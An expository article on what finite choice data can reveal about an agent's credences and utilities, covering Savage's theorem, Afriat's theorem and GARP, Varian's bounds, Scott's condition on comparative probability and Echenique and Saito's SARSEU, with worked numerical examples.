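# Partial identification of credence and utility from finitely many choices

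## What does it mean to infer credence and utility from finitely many choices?

Decision theorists explain an agent's choices by its credences, which are how likely it takes the possible circumstances to be, and its utilities, which are how much it values the possible outcomes of each option. Inferring credence and utility means working backwards from observed choices to the values that explain them. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that both can be fully recovered from a rich enough set of preferences, but that set has to be infinite, and an observer only ever sees finitely many choices. Many combinations of credence and utility usually explain those choices equally well. Partial identification is the study of which combinations do, and so of what can be concluded from the choices even though the exact values remain open.

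A woman sets out on a long walk and brings her umbrella. She may be nearly sure of rain and mind getting wet only a little more than carrying the umbrella, or she may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. Both explanations fit her choice, so we can't tell from that choice alone which is correct.

### States, outcomes, acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the umbrella to introduce the standard vocabulary. A *state* is a way the world might be, which the agent does not control. An *outcome* is what she ends up with. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state, so that one can write a decision as a table with acts for rows and states for columns:

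| | it rains | it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| take umbrella | dry, encumbered | dry, encumbered |
| leave umbrella | wet | dry, free |

Her credence is a probability function P over the states, and her utility is a function u that gives each outcome a number. The *subjective expected utility* (SEU) of an act f is the sum, over states s, of credence times the utility of what f yields there:

SEU(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

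According to the SEU model, an agent chooses the act with the highest sum of credence-weighted utilities. With a credence of 0.6 in rain and utilities of 0 for wet, 5 for encumbered and 10 for free, taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent takes it. The choice depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the agent should leave it.

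The zero and unit of the utilities, however, do not matter. If we multiply the first set of numbers by 3 and add 7, the two acts score 22 and 19, and the umbrella still has the higher score. Credences sum to one, so adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to every act's score. Multiplying every utility by a positive number multiplies every score by that number. Neither change affects how the acts rank, so no choice can reveal the zero or the unit, just as no fact about heat settles whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

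One may as well set the worst outcome (wet) at 0 and the best (free and dry) at 1. A single number m then describes her utilities, namely how far up that scale carrying the umbrella lies. In the first set of numbers m is 1/2, in the second it is 1/3. Write p for her credence in rain. Taking the umbrella scores m, leaving it scores 1 − p, and so her choice tells the observer that

p + m ≥ 1.

The confident walker with p = 0.9 and m = 0.2 and the rain-hating walker with p = 0.2 and m = 0.9 both satisfy this. If p and m are the axes of a unit square, the choice rules out the half below a diagonal. This constrains the pair but not credence alone, because every value of p strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with some value of m, and vice versa.

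### What Savage proved, and from what

Suppose the walker can choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a coin lands heads. If she prefers to bet on rain, she presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. Savage used this idea to define comparative belief. To get from comparisons to numbers, suppose the coin is tossed ten times and she thinks the 1,024 possible sequences are equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on some 600 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 601 of them than on rain, her credence in rain is between 600/1,024 and 601/1,024. More tosses narrow this range, but only an unlimited number of them can narrow it to a single number.

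Utility can be inferred in a similar way. We find m by looking for the probability at which she is indifferent between carrying the umbrella for sure and a gamble that leaves her free and dry with that probability, and wet otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* traces this method to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, then there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u unique up to its zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another just when its SEU is higher. Some of the axioms are plausible consistency requirements, such as that preferences must not be cyclic and that states in which two acts yield the same outcome must not affect the choice between them. The uniqueness, though, comes from two assumptions of a different kind,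 which concern how wide a range of acts she has preferences over.

The first is that the agent compares *every* act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. This includes acts that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves the walker soaked by rain on a dry day. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, illustrate the problem with Savage's own example of a man making an omelet. Five good eggs are in the bowl and the sixth may be rotten. Savage's framework requires a constant act, one that produces a good six-egg omelet in every state, including the state in which the sixth egg is rotten. The man must weigh this impossible act just as he weighs his real options. Gaifman and Liu show that a much weaker requirement is enough for acts with finitely many outcomes, namely that there are two constant acts of unequal value.

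Their repair keeps the second assumption, that states can be divided ever more finely. Savage's sixth axiom, P6, is roughly that if the agent prefers g to f, then for any outcome X, however good or bad, the states can be divided into finitely many events small enough to meet the following condition. If X replaces the outcome of either f or g on any one of these events, the agent still prefers g to f. Repeated coin tosses could provide such events, since "rain and twenty heads in a row" is a very small event. But the axiom requires infinitely many events. Savage's original version requires at least as many as there are real numbers. Gaifman and Liu reduce this to a countable infinity, which is still more than anyone can ask about.

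The theorem's probability function P is unique only within the SEU model. Some quite different formula might generate the same preferences, so P and u need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. This caveat appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* and goes back to Lyle Zynda and to Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg.

### Why a finite list falls short

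A finite list of choices cannot supply all the preferences Savage assumes. Ten states and three outcomes already make 59,049 acts and about 1.7 billion pairs to compare, and P6 requires infinitely many states. Gaifman and Liu point out that even if an observer learned every preference in a model with finitely many events, those preferences would constrain the probabilities and utilities but generally not determine them. Each strict preference means that one act has a higher SEU than another. If a particular P and u satisfy finitely many such inequalities, each by some margin, then small enough changes to P and u will still satisfy them all.

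Indifference can determine a credence exactly because it gives an equation rather than an inequality. For example, an agent who is exactly indifferent between a prize if it rains and the same prize if it does not has a credence of exactly one half in rain. But many experiments use *forced choices*, in which the agent must pick one of the listed options and cannot express indifference or decline, so they yield only inequalities.

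A finite list of choices also cannot test the richness assumptions. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2017) explain why in *General revealed preference theory*, using an example from Karl Popper. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no finite number of white swans refutes "there is a black swan". Transitivity is like the first claim, because three choices in a cycle refute it if each reveals a strict preference. P6 contains a claim like the second, that a fine enough division of the states exists. If one division fails, a finer one might work. No finite number of successes proves P6 either, because it covers every pair of acts and every outcome. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions in general have no content for finite collections of options. Forced choices also cannot test completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two acts, because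 the agent must choose even without a preference.

One might hope to drop the untestable axioms and check the rest against the data. This does not work, and the standard counterexample is a famous one. Of a hundred numbered tickets, one will come up. First choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the others. Then choose again, with the prize on tickets 35 to 100 cut to nothing in both options. Many people take the certain $2,400 the first time and the gamble the second time. No utility function allows this, because the difference in expected utility between gamble and alternative is the same both times:

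0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0) − 0.34 u($2,400).

The same quantity cannot be negative for one choice and positive for the other. Yet Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, observe that a program checking the classical axioms one by one on these two choices would find no violation. The relevant axiom, independence, requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefer it after both are diluted with the same third lottery. Both observed pairs are dilutions of a third pair that she was never asked about, and neither is a dilution of the other, so the axiom holds vacuously. The full theory applies the axioms to an unlimited set of comparisons, and without those comparisons the axioms rule out less. It is safer to set Savage's axioms aside and check directly whether any credence and utility fit the choices.

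### Does any pair fit, and how many do?

A *data set* is a finite list of menus together with the option chosen from each. A credence–utility pair *rationalizes* the data set if, under that pair, no option on any menu has a higher SEU than the one chosen. The *identified set* contains all the pairs that rationalize the data under the stated assumptions. The data *point-identify* a quantity if only one value is consistent with them, and *partially identify* it if they rule out some values but leave several.

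The stated assumptions are needed because complete indifference rationalizes any behaviour. An agent who assigns the same utility to every outcome finds every option optimal, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. They therefore restrict in advance the preferences under consideration. The umbrella example did this implicitly by assuming that wet is worst and free is best. Lim and Strzalecki instead read each choice as a strict preference, which excludes the indifferent agent but also excludes genuine ties.

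Suppose the observer also offers the walker a choice between ten pounds if it rains and ten pounds if it stays dry, and she picks the second. If she likes money and values ten pounds equally in either weather, her credence in rain is at most one half. The inference would fail if the value of the money depended on the weather. Since p + m ≥ 1, m must be at least one half, so the bet also constrains her utility for carrying an umbrella, even though its payoffs don't involve umbrellas. The identified set shrinks from half of the square to an eighth.

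Suppose we now offer her the same bet with twenty pounds instead of ten, and she picks rain. If ties are allowed, only p = 1/2 is consistent with her choices, so the data point-identify her credence. If each choice must reveal a strict preference, no credence is consistent with her choices.

For any data set, we can ask whether the identified set is empty and how large it is. The first question is a test of the SEU model, and the second is about identifying the model's parameters, assuming it holds. Economists have long worked on the first question, and Afriat's theorem on purchases from budgets is central to that work. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, uses "empirical content" to mean the data sets that a theory can accommodate. He adds that when nobody has told the agent the probabilities, they become part of what has to explain the data. This gives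 the model more freedom to pass a test and leaves more unknowns to identify.

Finding a utility function that fits a subject's choices is evidence for expected utility only if some possible choices would have violated the theory. Lim and Strzalecki prove that when prizes are drawn at random from a continuous range, some utility function fits the answers with probability one, whatever the answers are, because each question introduces new prizes whose utilities can be adjusted to fit. In choices13k, a large experiment in which subjects chose between randomly generated lotteries, none of the 4,741 subjects violated expected utility, because none could have. When Lim and Strzalecki also required utility to increase with money, 2,035 of the subjects had faced questions that could expose a violation, and 414 of those subjects violated the theory.

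Passing a severe test would not settle the second question either. More data can help, because Chambers, Echenique and Lambert give conditions under which the preferences that rationalize an ever longer series of choices converge on the subject's own. But this result only concerns the limit, and after any finite number of choices the observer still has a set of preferences that fit the data.

Savage's axioms concern every conceivable comparison, and nobody can put all of these to a language model. But one can easily generate thousands of choice problems and collect the model's answers, so Andrews proposes evaluating models with tests designed for finite data. He argues that if a model passes such a test, no further test of the same data can reject it as irrational. He also makes clear that the credence and utility that rationalize its answers could both be terrible. How precisely the answers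 identify that credence and utility depends on the size of the identified set. Asking more questions narrows the set only if the credence-utility pairs still in it imply different answers to those questions.

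## When can some utility function explain a finite set of choices?

If an agent knows exactly what each option will bring, her utilities have to explain her choices without any help from credences. Economists have an exact test of whether any utility function fits such choices. They developed it for shopping, where the prices show which other purchases a shopper could have afforded.

### Budgets and cycles

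Suppose a shopper can buy rice and beans in any amounts she likes. The bundle (2, 4) is two kilos of rice and four of beans, and prices per kilo are listed in the same order. At prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 4), which costs 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. She could have bought (4, 2) for 8 and spent the remaining 2 on a little more of both. If more is always better, (2, 4) must be strictly better for her than (4, 2). On another day, at prices (2, 1), she buys (4, 2) for 10 when (2, 4) costs 8. By the same reasoning, (4, 2) must be strictly better than (2, 4). Unless her tastes changed, no utility function in which more is always better can explain both purchases.

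The observer records the prices pₜ and the purchased bundle xₜ for each shopping trip t. On that trip, a bundle x would have cost pₜ·x. The purchased bundle xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to x if x would have cost no more than xₜ, and *strictly* so if x would have cost less. These comparisons form chains. If a is directly revealed preferred to b, and b to c, then a must be at least as good as c, even if the shopper could not afford c when she bought a. A bundle is *revealed preferred* to every bundle that such a chain reaches, and this relation is the *transitive closure* of the direct one. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a is revealed preferred to b, then b is never strictly directly revealed preferred to a.

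With two goods, it is enough to look for contradictory pairs of purchases like the one above, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. With three goods it is not. Suppose a shopper buys one litre of a single drink on each of three trips, at these prices per litre:

| | wine | milk | juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys wine | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| buys milk | 4 | 3 | 2 |
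| buys juice | 2 | 4 | 3 |

On each trip, she passes up something cheaper. Her purchases imply that she prefers wine to milk, milk to juice and juice to wine, although no two of her choices contradict each other.

The number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of trips, but a program doesn't have to check them one by one. It can first compute the transitive closure, by repeatedly joining chains that share a link, and then check each pair of trips once. According to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), the work grows with the cube of the number of trips, so twice as many trips take about eight times as long. Researchers have run this test on language models as well as people. One small slip is enough to fail it, so they often also report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how serious the violations are.

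GARP relies on the consumer having something to spend her leftover money on. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who can buy only whole units, and who picks (1, 0) at prices (3, 2) and (0, 1) at prices (2, 3). Both times she pays 3 when the other good costs 2, which violates GARP. But she may like the two goods equally, since the 1 she could have saved would have bought nothing. If she can spend her change on a divisible good, even one that the observer does not see, she will satisfy GARP as long as she maximizes utility.

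### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that anyone who maximizes a utility function that favours more will satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to use such results to test purchase data, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming any particular formula for utility. In its modern form, Afriat's theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent for any finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets:

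1. Some complete and transitive preference rationalizes the purchases, and for every bundle there is a better one arbitrarily close by.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every trip, such that for all trips s and t

   uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ).

4. A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the purchases.

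The formulas in condition 3 are the *Afriat inequalities*. One can read uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λₜ as the value of an extra unit of money on that trip. If xₛ would have cost 3 more than xₜ on trip t, it can be better by at most 3λₜ, and if it would have cost 3 less, it must be worse by at least 3λₜ. For the two contradictory purchases of rice and beans, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible for positive λ₁ and λ₂.

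When the purchases satisfy GARP, one can find the numbers by linear programming or build them up one trip at a time. An example from Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, has three purchases: A = (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), B = (2, 2) at prices (2, 2) and C = (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). The bundles would have cost:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| when she bought A | 6 | 6 | 4 |
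| when she bought B | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| when she bought C | 9 | 6 | 5 |

She could have afforded B and C when she bought A, and C when she bought B, but neither A nor B when she bought C. The purchases therefore satisfy GARP. Fostel and colleagues' inductive method adds each bundle after those she could not afford when she bought it, so the order here is A, B, C.

We start with u = 0 and λ = 1 for A. The inequality for A limits B's utility to at most 0 + 1 × (6 − 6) = 0, so we set it to 0. A's utility must then be at most 0 + λ × (10 − 8), where λ is B's, and λ = 1 is large enough. The inequalities for A and B both limit C's utility to at most −2, so we set it to −2. C's λ must satisfy 0 ≤ −2 + 4λ because of A and 0 ≤ −2 + λ because of B, so we choose λ = 2. A large enough λ always works at this step because the earlier bundles all cost more than she spent. Ties in cost can complicate the step,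 but Fostel and colleagues' proof covers them.

These numbers give us a utility function for every bundle, including those she never bought:

U(x) = the smallest, over all trips t, of uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ).

In the example, a bundle of r kilos of rice and b of beans has utility

U(r, b) = min{r + 2b − 6, 2r + 2b − 8, 4r + 2b − 12}.

Each expression inside the brackets is linear and increases with both goods, so their minimum is increasing and concave. At xₜ, trip t's expression equals uₜ, and the Afriat inequalities ensure that no other trip's expression is smaller, so U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any bundle x that she could have afforded on trip t costs no more than xₜ, so trip t's expression is at most uₜ at x, and U(x) is too. Her purchase was therefore optimal.

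### Why concavity is untestable

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mixture of two bundles is always at least the corresponding average of their utilities. Many people's preferences surely don't fit this. For example, someone may enjoy an evening of wine or an evening of beer more than an evening of half wine and half beer. Yet conditions 1 and 4 of the theorem are equivalent, so if some utility function that favours more explains the purchases, a concave one does too.

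Polisson and Renou trace this to the fact that many sets of numbers can represent the same ranking. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0. The bundle halfway between A and C is (3, 1). It cost 8 when she bought B for 8, so it cannot be better than B, and its utility is at most 1. A concave function would have to give it at least (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so her utility function is not concave. But her purchases depend only on how she ranks bundles, so we can replace 10, 1 and 0 with 3/4, 1/2 and 0, which keep A, B and C in the same order. A concave function now has to give (3, 1) at least 3/8, which is possible because the upper limit is B's utility of 1/2. Because there are only finitely many purchased bundles, we can always shrink the gaps between the higher utilities enough for a concave function to fit.

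The observer also never sees the choices that would reveal that an agent's utility is non-concave. A shopper facing fixed prices does not buy an evening split equally between two options if she would rather spend it all on either one. Polisson and Renou quote Paul Samuelson's 1950 remark that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

Concavity can have testable consequences in other settings. If the budget is not linear, for instance because the seller gives a bulk discount, some increasing function may fit the choices even though no concave function does. Expected utility also limits our freedom to shrink the steps, since its utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Some properties, such as differentiability, are testable even with linear budgets. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that if a shopper buys the same mixture of rice and beans at two different price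 ratios, no differentiable utility function fits, because her indifference curve (the curve through all the bundles she likes equally) must have a kink there.

### Passing without a ranking

Now suppose the shopper buys (4, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 4) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase costs 10, and each time the other bundle would have cost 11. Her choices satisfy GARP, but only because she could not afford the other bundle either time. Her purchases therefore do not show which bundle she prefers.

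Setting both u's to 10 and both λ's to 1 gives

U(r, b) = min{r + 2b, 2r + b},

which gives both bundles a utility of 10. Adding 1 to the first expression in the brackets raises (4, 3) to 11 and leaves (3, 4) at 10. Adding 1 to the second instead does the reverse. All three functions rationalize both purchases. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading too much into a constructed utility function for this reason. If none of the purchased bundles was affordable when the shopper bought another, then for *any* ranking of them there is a concave utility function that agrees with it and fits the data. The construction also produces indifferences for which there is no evidence. The function above gives ten kilos of rice and no beans the same utility as (4, 3).

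The purchases are still informative. At the same prices and spending, the shopper could have bought (2, 4) and (4, 2), which would have violated GARP. Someone who picked a point at random on each budget line would violate it one time in nine. We can also forecast her purchases from a new budget by ruling out those that would violate GARP, as *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) describes. Suppose that both goods cost 1 and she spends 7, enough for either of her earlier bundles. If she bought more than four kilos of rice, the new bundle would be revealed preferred to (4, 3). But the new bundle would have cost less than 10 when she bought (4, 3), so (4, 3) would be strictly revealed preferred to it. If she bought less than three kilos, (3, 4) would give the same contradiction. To satisfy GARP, she must buy between three and four kilos of rice, although the budget alone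 would allow anything from none to seven.

### Which unobserved comparisons do the purchases settle?

Some comparisons follow from the data even though the shopper never faced them. For example, she never chose between (5, 4) and (7, 1), and neither contains more of both goods. But she bought (4, 3) for 10 when (7, 1) would have cost 9, and (5, 4) contains more of both goods than (4, 3), so she must prefer (5, 4) to (7, 1).

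Varian's bounds extend this to more comparisons. For a bundle x that she has not bought, Varian considers every set of prices at which she could buy x without violating GARP. If buying x would reveal it strictly preferred to y at all of those prices, he counts y as worse than x. He finds the bundles that are better than x by swapping x and y in this test. The indifference curve through x must run between the better and worse bundles. Crawford and De Rock show that after a single purchase these bounds can be far apart, so very different indifference curves fit. More purchases can bring the bounds closer together, and they meet in the limit as the observed prices and quantities become dense.

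The bundle x = (3.5, 3.5) is halfway between the bundles (4, 3) and (3, 4) that she bought. It would have cost 10.5 on both trips, which was more than she could afford, so buying it now would not violate GARP at any prices. At any prices, at least one of (4, 3) and (3, 4) costs no more than x, so buying x would reveal it preferred to that bundle. Both bundles are strictly revealed preferred to (4, 1), which cost less on each trip. We can therefore conclude by Varian's method that she prefers x to (4, 1).

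This argument assumes that she would buy (3.5, 3.5) at some prices. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016) point out in *Non-Parametric Bounds for Non-Convex Preferences* that this need not be true of someone who dislikes mixtures. In their example, an investor buys payoffs in two equally likely states, and her utility is the square root of the larger payoff plus a quarter of the square root of the smaller one. Applied to two of her purchases, Varian's bounds imply that she prefers a safe portfolio that pays 1.39 in either state to a risky one that pays 0.39 in one state and 1.806 in the other. But her utility is about 1.47 for the safe portfolio and 1.50 for the risky one, so she actually prefers the risky one.

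Halevy and colleagues propose drawing narrower conclusions, assuming only that more is better. Their method ranks one bundle above another only when a chain leads from the first to the second, where each link is either a purchase or a comparison in which one bundle has more of both goods. It can compare (5, 4) with (7, 1) this way, but it leaves unranked the investor's two portfolios and the shopper's (3.5, 3.5) and (4, 1). Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2014), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, prove that nothing more can be recovered without further assumptions. If no chain leads from one bundle to another, some continuous and increasing utility function fits all the purchases and ranks the second bundle higher.

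Varian's bounds are therefore only as credible as the assumption that the agent likes mixtures, and Afriat's theorem implies that no number of choices from ordinary budgets can test that assumption. We can test it instead by offering her the two bundles and asking which she prefers. Halevy and colleagues recommend such pairwise choices for detecting preferences that choices from linear budgets can't reveal.

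### Forced choices without prices

Many choices, such as one between tea, coffee and juice, involve options that have no prices or quantities. The central result for these choices is a theorem that Marcel Richter published in 1966, which applies to options of any kind. It assumes that the observer knows every option the agent finds acceptable on each menu. An option is revealed preferred to another if it is acceptable on a menu that contains both, and strictly so if the other is not acceptable on that menu. Richter's *congruence axiom* forbids cycles of revealed preference that contain a strict step. He proved that the axiom holds exactly when there is a complete and transitive preference whose best options on each menu are the acceptable ones.

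A forced choice shows only one acceptable option, so the observer again has to exclude total indifference by assumption. For choices between drinks, the observer can read each answer as a strict preference, rather than assume that more is better, as with shopping. The congruence axiom then forbids all cycles, so someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea violates it. Someone who likes the three drinks equally and answers each question at random will also violate it one time in four.

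Choices can be tested even when ties are allowed, if some options are obviously better than others. Suppose someone picks four dollars over a mug, and the mug over five dollars. Then four dollars must be at least as good to her as five. If she prefers more money to less, no utility function can explain both choices. Nishimura and colleagues' general theorem covers such cases by adding the known comparisons to the chains of revealed preference. Afriat's and Richter's approaches are special cases of it.

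If the answers express strict preferences and contain no cycle, we can rank the options. At least one option must never have lost to another, since otherwise we could keep moving from each option to one that beat it, and with finitely many options we would eventually complete a cycle. We put an unbeaten option first, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Any numbers that decrease down the list will serve as utilities.

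Ten options make 45 pairs. If the agent answers all 45 questions without a cycle, only one ranking fits. Nine answers can be enough if they compare each option with the next one down, because transitivity then settles the other 36 comparisons. But no answers to those nine questions could form a cycle, so they do not test whether she has a ranking at all. The full set of questions is a severe test, since someone who answered at random would avoid cycles about 12% of the time with five options and about once in ten million attempts with ten. With fewer answers, several rankings may fit. For example, if we know only that she prefers a to b and c to d, there are six possible rankings of the four options.

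Even a complete ranking contains no information about intensity. An agent who barely prefers tea to coffee but strongly prefers coffee to juice gives the same answers as one with the strengths reversed. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit both agents' answers, and so do 100, 2 and 1. In the umbrella example, if the walker could choose directly between being free and dry, carrying the umbrella and getting wet, her answers would confirm the order of the three outcomes. But the utility m of carrying the umbrella could still be any number strictly between 0 and 1. To narrow it down, the observer has to offer her gambles, and her choices between them also depend on her credences.

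## When can one credence function and one utility function explain the choices together?

If every bet offers the same two prizes, an agent's choices between bets depend only on her credences. Suppose exactly one of five horses, A to E, will win a race. Each bet covers some of the horses and pays ten pounds if one of them wins, and nothing otherwise. If we set the utility of ten pounds at 1 and of nothing at 0, the SEU of a bet is the agent's credence that one of its horses will win. If she picks a bet on A or C over a bet on D, she must think it at least as likely that A or C will win as that D will.

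### Comparing probabilities

The statistician Bruno de Finetti asked whether a few simple conditions on such comparisons guarantee that some credence function fits them. The comparisons have to be complete and transitive. No bet may rank below the bet that covers no horses, and the bet that covers all of them must rank above it. Finally, if neither of two bets covers a certain horse, adding that horse to both must not change which is better. Any credence function obeys these conditions. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg proved in 1959 that they are also sufficient for up to four states, but not for five. Their counterexample contains four choices:

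| she picks a bet on | over a bet on |
|---|---|
| A or C | D |
| A or D | B or C |
| C or D | A or E |
| B or E | A, C or D |

Suppose each choice expresses a strict preference. Then her credence in winning each bet on the left must be higher than her credence in winning the bet beside it, so the credences in the left column must have the higher total. But A, C and D each appear twice in each column, and B and E each appear once. Both totals are therefore 2P(A) + P(B) + 2P(C) + 2P(D) + P(E), so no credence function fits the choices.

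A search for cycles would miss this contradiction, because no bet appears in both columns. The agent could even compare all 32 possible bets without violating any of de Finetti's conditions. Suppose horses A to E have weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and she prefers the bet with the larger total weight. Among bets that have no horse in common, the only ties are the four pairs in the table, where the totals are 6, 7, 11 and 12. She breaks those ties as the table does. If tied bets overlap, she ignores the horses they share and compares the rest. No three bets have the same total, so breaking the ties cannot create a cycle. All 496 comparisons then satisfy de Finetti's conditions, but no credence function fits them.

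In 1964 the logician Dana Scott published a condition that works for any finite number of states. A finite list of strict preferences between bets violates it if we can select some of the agent's choices, repeating them if necessary, so that every state appears at least as often in the rejected bets as in the chosen ones. The totals in the horse example show why no credence function can explain those choices.

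The converse holds because each choice gives a linear inequality in the credences. If finitely many linear inequalities have no solution, we can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a contradiction. The coefficients are whole numbers, so the multipliers can be whole numbers too, and multiplying an inequality by three amounts to counting that choice three times. Linear programming will find either a credence function that fits the choices or a collection of choices that rules one out.

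But forced choices need not express strict preferences. If we allow ties, the four choices fit credences equal to the weights above divided by 24, which make all four pairs equally likely. To rule this out, the observer can raise the prize on the right-hand bets to £11. If the agent still picks the left-hand bets at £10, adding up her choices gives T · u(£10) ≥ T · u(£11), where T is the total credence in each column and winning nothing has a utility of 0. Since T is positive, the inequality can't hold if she prefers more money to less.

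### When neither credence nor utility is known

The credences cancelled in that calculation because the two columns balanced. In general, an agent who chooses act f over act g only reveals that

Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) · u(g(s)).

Each term in the inequality multiplies an unknown credence by an unknown utility. The inequality is *bilinear*: it becomes linear once we fix either the credences or the utilities. If the prizes depend on the roll of a fair die, the observer knows the probabilities and can find utilities by linear programming. If she knows the utilities, she can find the credences in the same way. The umbrella choice also gave a linear inequality, but only because taking the umbrella had the same outcome in either weather.

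When credence and utility are both unknown, a pair that lies between two fitting pairs may not fit the choices itself. Suppose the walker picks twenty pounds if it stays dry over ten pounds if it rains. We set the utility of nothing at 0 and of twenty pounds at 1. A credence of 0.5 in rain and a utility of 0.9 for ten pounds fit her choice, since 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 is less than 0.5. So do a credence of 0.9 and a utility of 0.1, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 is less than 0.1. The pair halfway between them, 0.7 and 0.5, doesn't fit, because it gives the rain bet an expected utility of 0.35 and the dry bet 0.3. With linear inequalities, any point between two solutions is also a solution. Linear programming depends on this property, which fails here.

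One could instead try many credence functions and look for utilities that fit the choices with each. If probabilities vary in steps of one percentage point, there are 101 credence functions to try for two states and about 4.6 million for five. The search might also miss credence functions that fit because they fall between the steps. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, note that there is no known efficient algorithm for deciding whether nonlinear systems of this kind have a solution. They found a way to avoid the problem for an agent who buys uncertain amounts of money at market prices.

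### Turning products into sums

Suppose an investor buys claims, each of which pays one pound if a particular state occurs. With two states, the purchase (5, 1) pays her five pounds in state 1 and one pound in state 2. Echenique and Saito assume that her utility for money is increasing and concave, so an extra pound never adds more utility when she is richer than when she is poorer. This makes her risk-averse or risk-neutral.

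We write xₜ(s) for the number of claims on state s in purchase t, pₜ(s) for their price and u′(x) for the *marginal utility* of money, which is the rate at which utility rises when she has x pounds. If she buys some of each claim, the last penny she spends on each must add the same expected utility. Otherwise she would do better to move money from one claim to another. So for every state and purchase,

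P(s) · u′(xₜ(s)) = λₜ · pₜ(s),

where λₜ is the expected utility of having slightly more to spend. Taking logarithms would not simplify the inequality for f and g, because it contains sums of products. But this equation contains only products, so its logarithm is

log P(s) + log u′(xₜ(s)) = log λₜ + log pₜ(s).

If we treat the logarithms as the unknowns, the equation is linear. Concavity also gives linear conditions, because the logarithm of marginal utility at a larger payoff cannot exceed the logarithm at a smaller one. Echenique and Saito prove that this system has a solution exactly when some concave, increasing utility function and some credence function with no zero probabilities rationalize the purchases. The utility function need not be differentiable, and the result also covers claims that the investor does not buy. To build the utility function, we only need marginal utilities that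 never rise as the payoffs rise. With several goods in each state, concavity is a more complicated condition that is not linear in the logarithms, so the method fails.

Suppose the investor buys (5, 1) at prices (1.2, 1) and later (3, 4) at prices (1, 1). She spends 7 each time. She could have bought (5, 1) for 6 on the second occasion, but (3, 4) would have cost 7.6 on the first. The purchases therefore satisfy GARP, and some utility function over pairs of payoffs explains them. To see whether SEU can explain them, we divide the equation for state 1 by the equation for state 2:

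- for (5, 1): P(1)u′(5) / P(2)u′(1) = 1.2
- for (3, 4): P(1)u′(3) / P(2)u′(4) = 1.

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels the credences:

[u′(5) / u′(3)] × [u′(4) / u′(1)] = 1.2.

But neither fraction can exceed 1, since marginal utility does not rise with money, so no credence function and concave utility function can explain both purchases. The investor has less money in state 1 and more in state 2 at (3, 4) than at (5, 1). A further claim on state 1 should therefore be worth at least as many claims on state 2 at (3, 4) as it was at (5, 1). But it was worth 1.2 claims at (5, 1), and she treats the two claims as equally valuable at (3, 4).

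### The axiom

The strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility (SARSEU) excludes every contradiction of this kind. It applies to any finite list of pairs of payoffs that meets three conditions:

1. In each pair, the payoff on the left is larger than the payoff on the right.
2. Each state appears on the left as many times as on the right.
3. Each purchase appears on the left as many times as on the right.

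Each pair in the list has a price ratio, which is the price of the left-hand claim divided by the price of the right-hand claim. SARSEU requires that the product of these ratios never exceed 1. Condition 1 ensures that the marginal utility on the left is no higher than on the right. Condition 2 makes the credences cancel and condition 3 makes the λ's cancel, so only prices remain.

In the example, we pair the payoffs of 5 and 3 in state 1, and of 4 and 1 in state 2. Each purchase appears once on the left and once on the right. The product is (1.2/1) × (1/1) = 1.2, which violates SARSEU. Echenique and Saito's main theorem is that purchases satisfy SARSEU if and only if SEU with a concave utility function rationalizes them.

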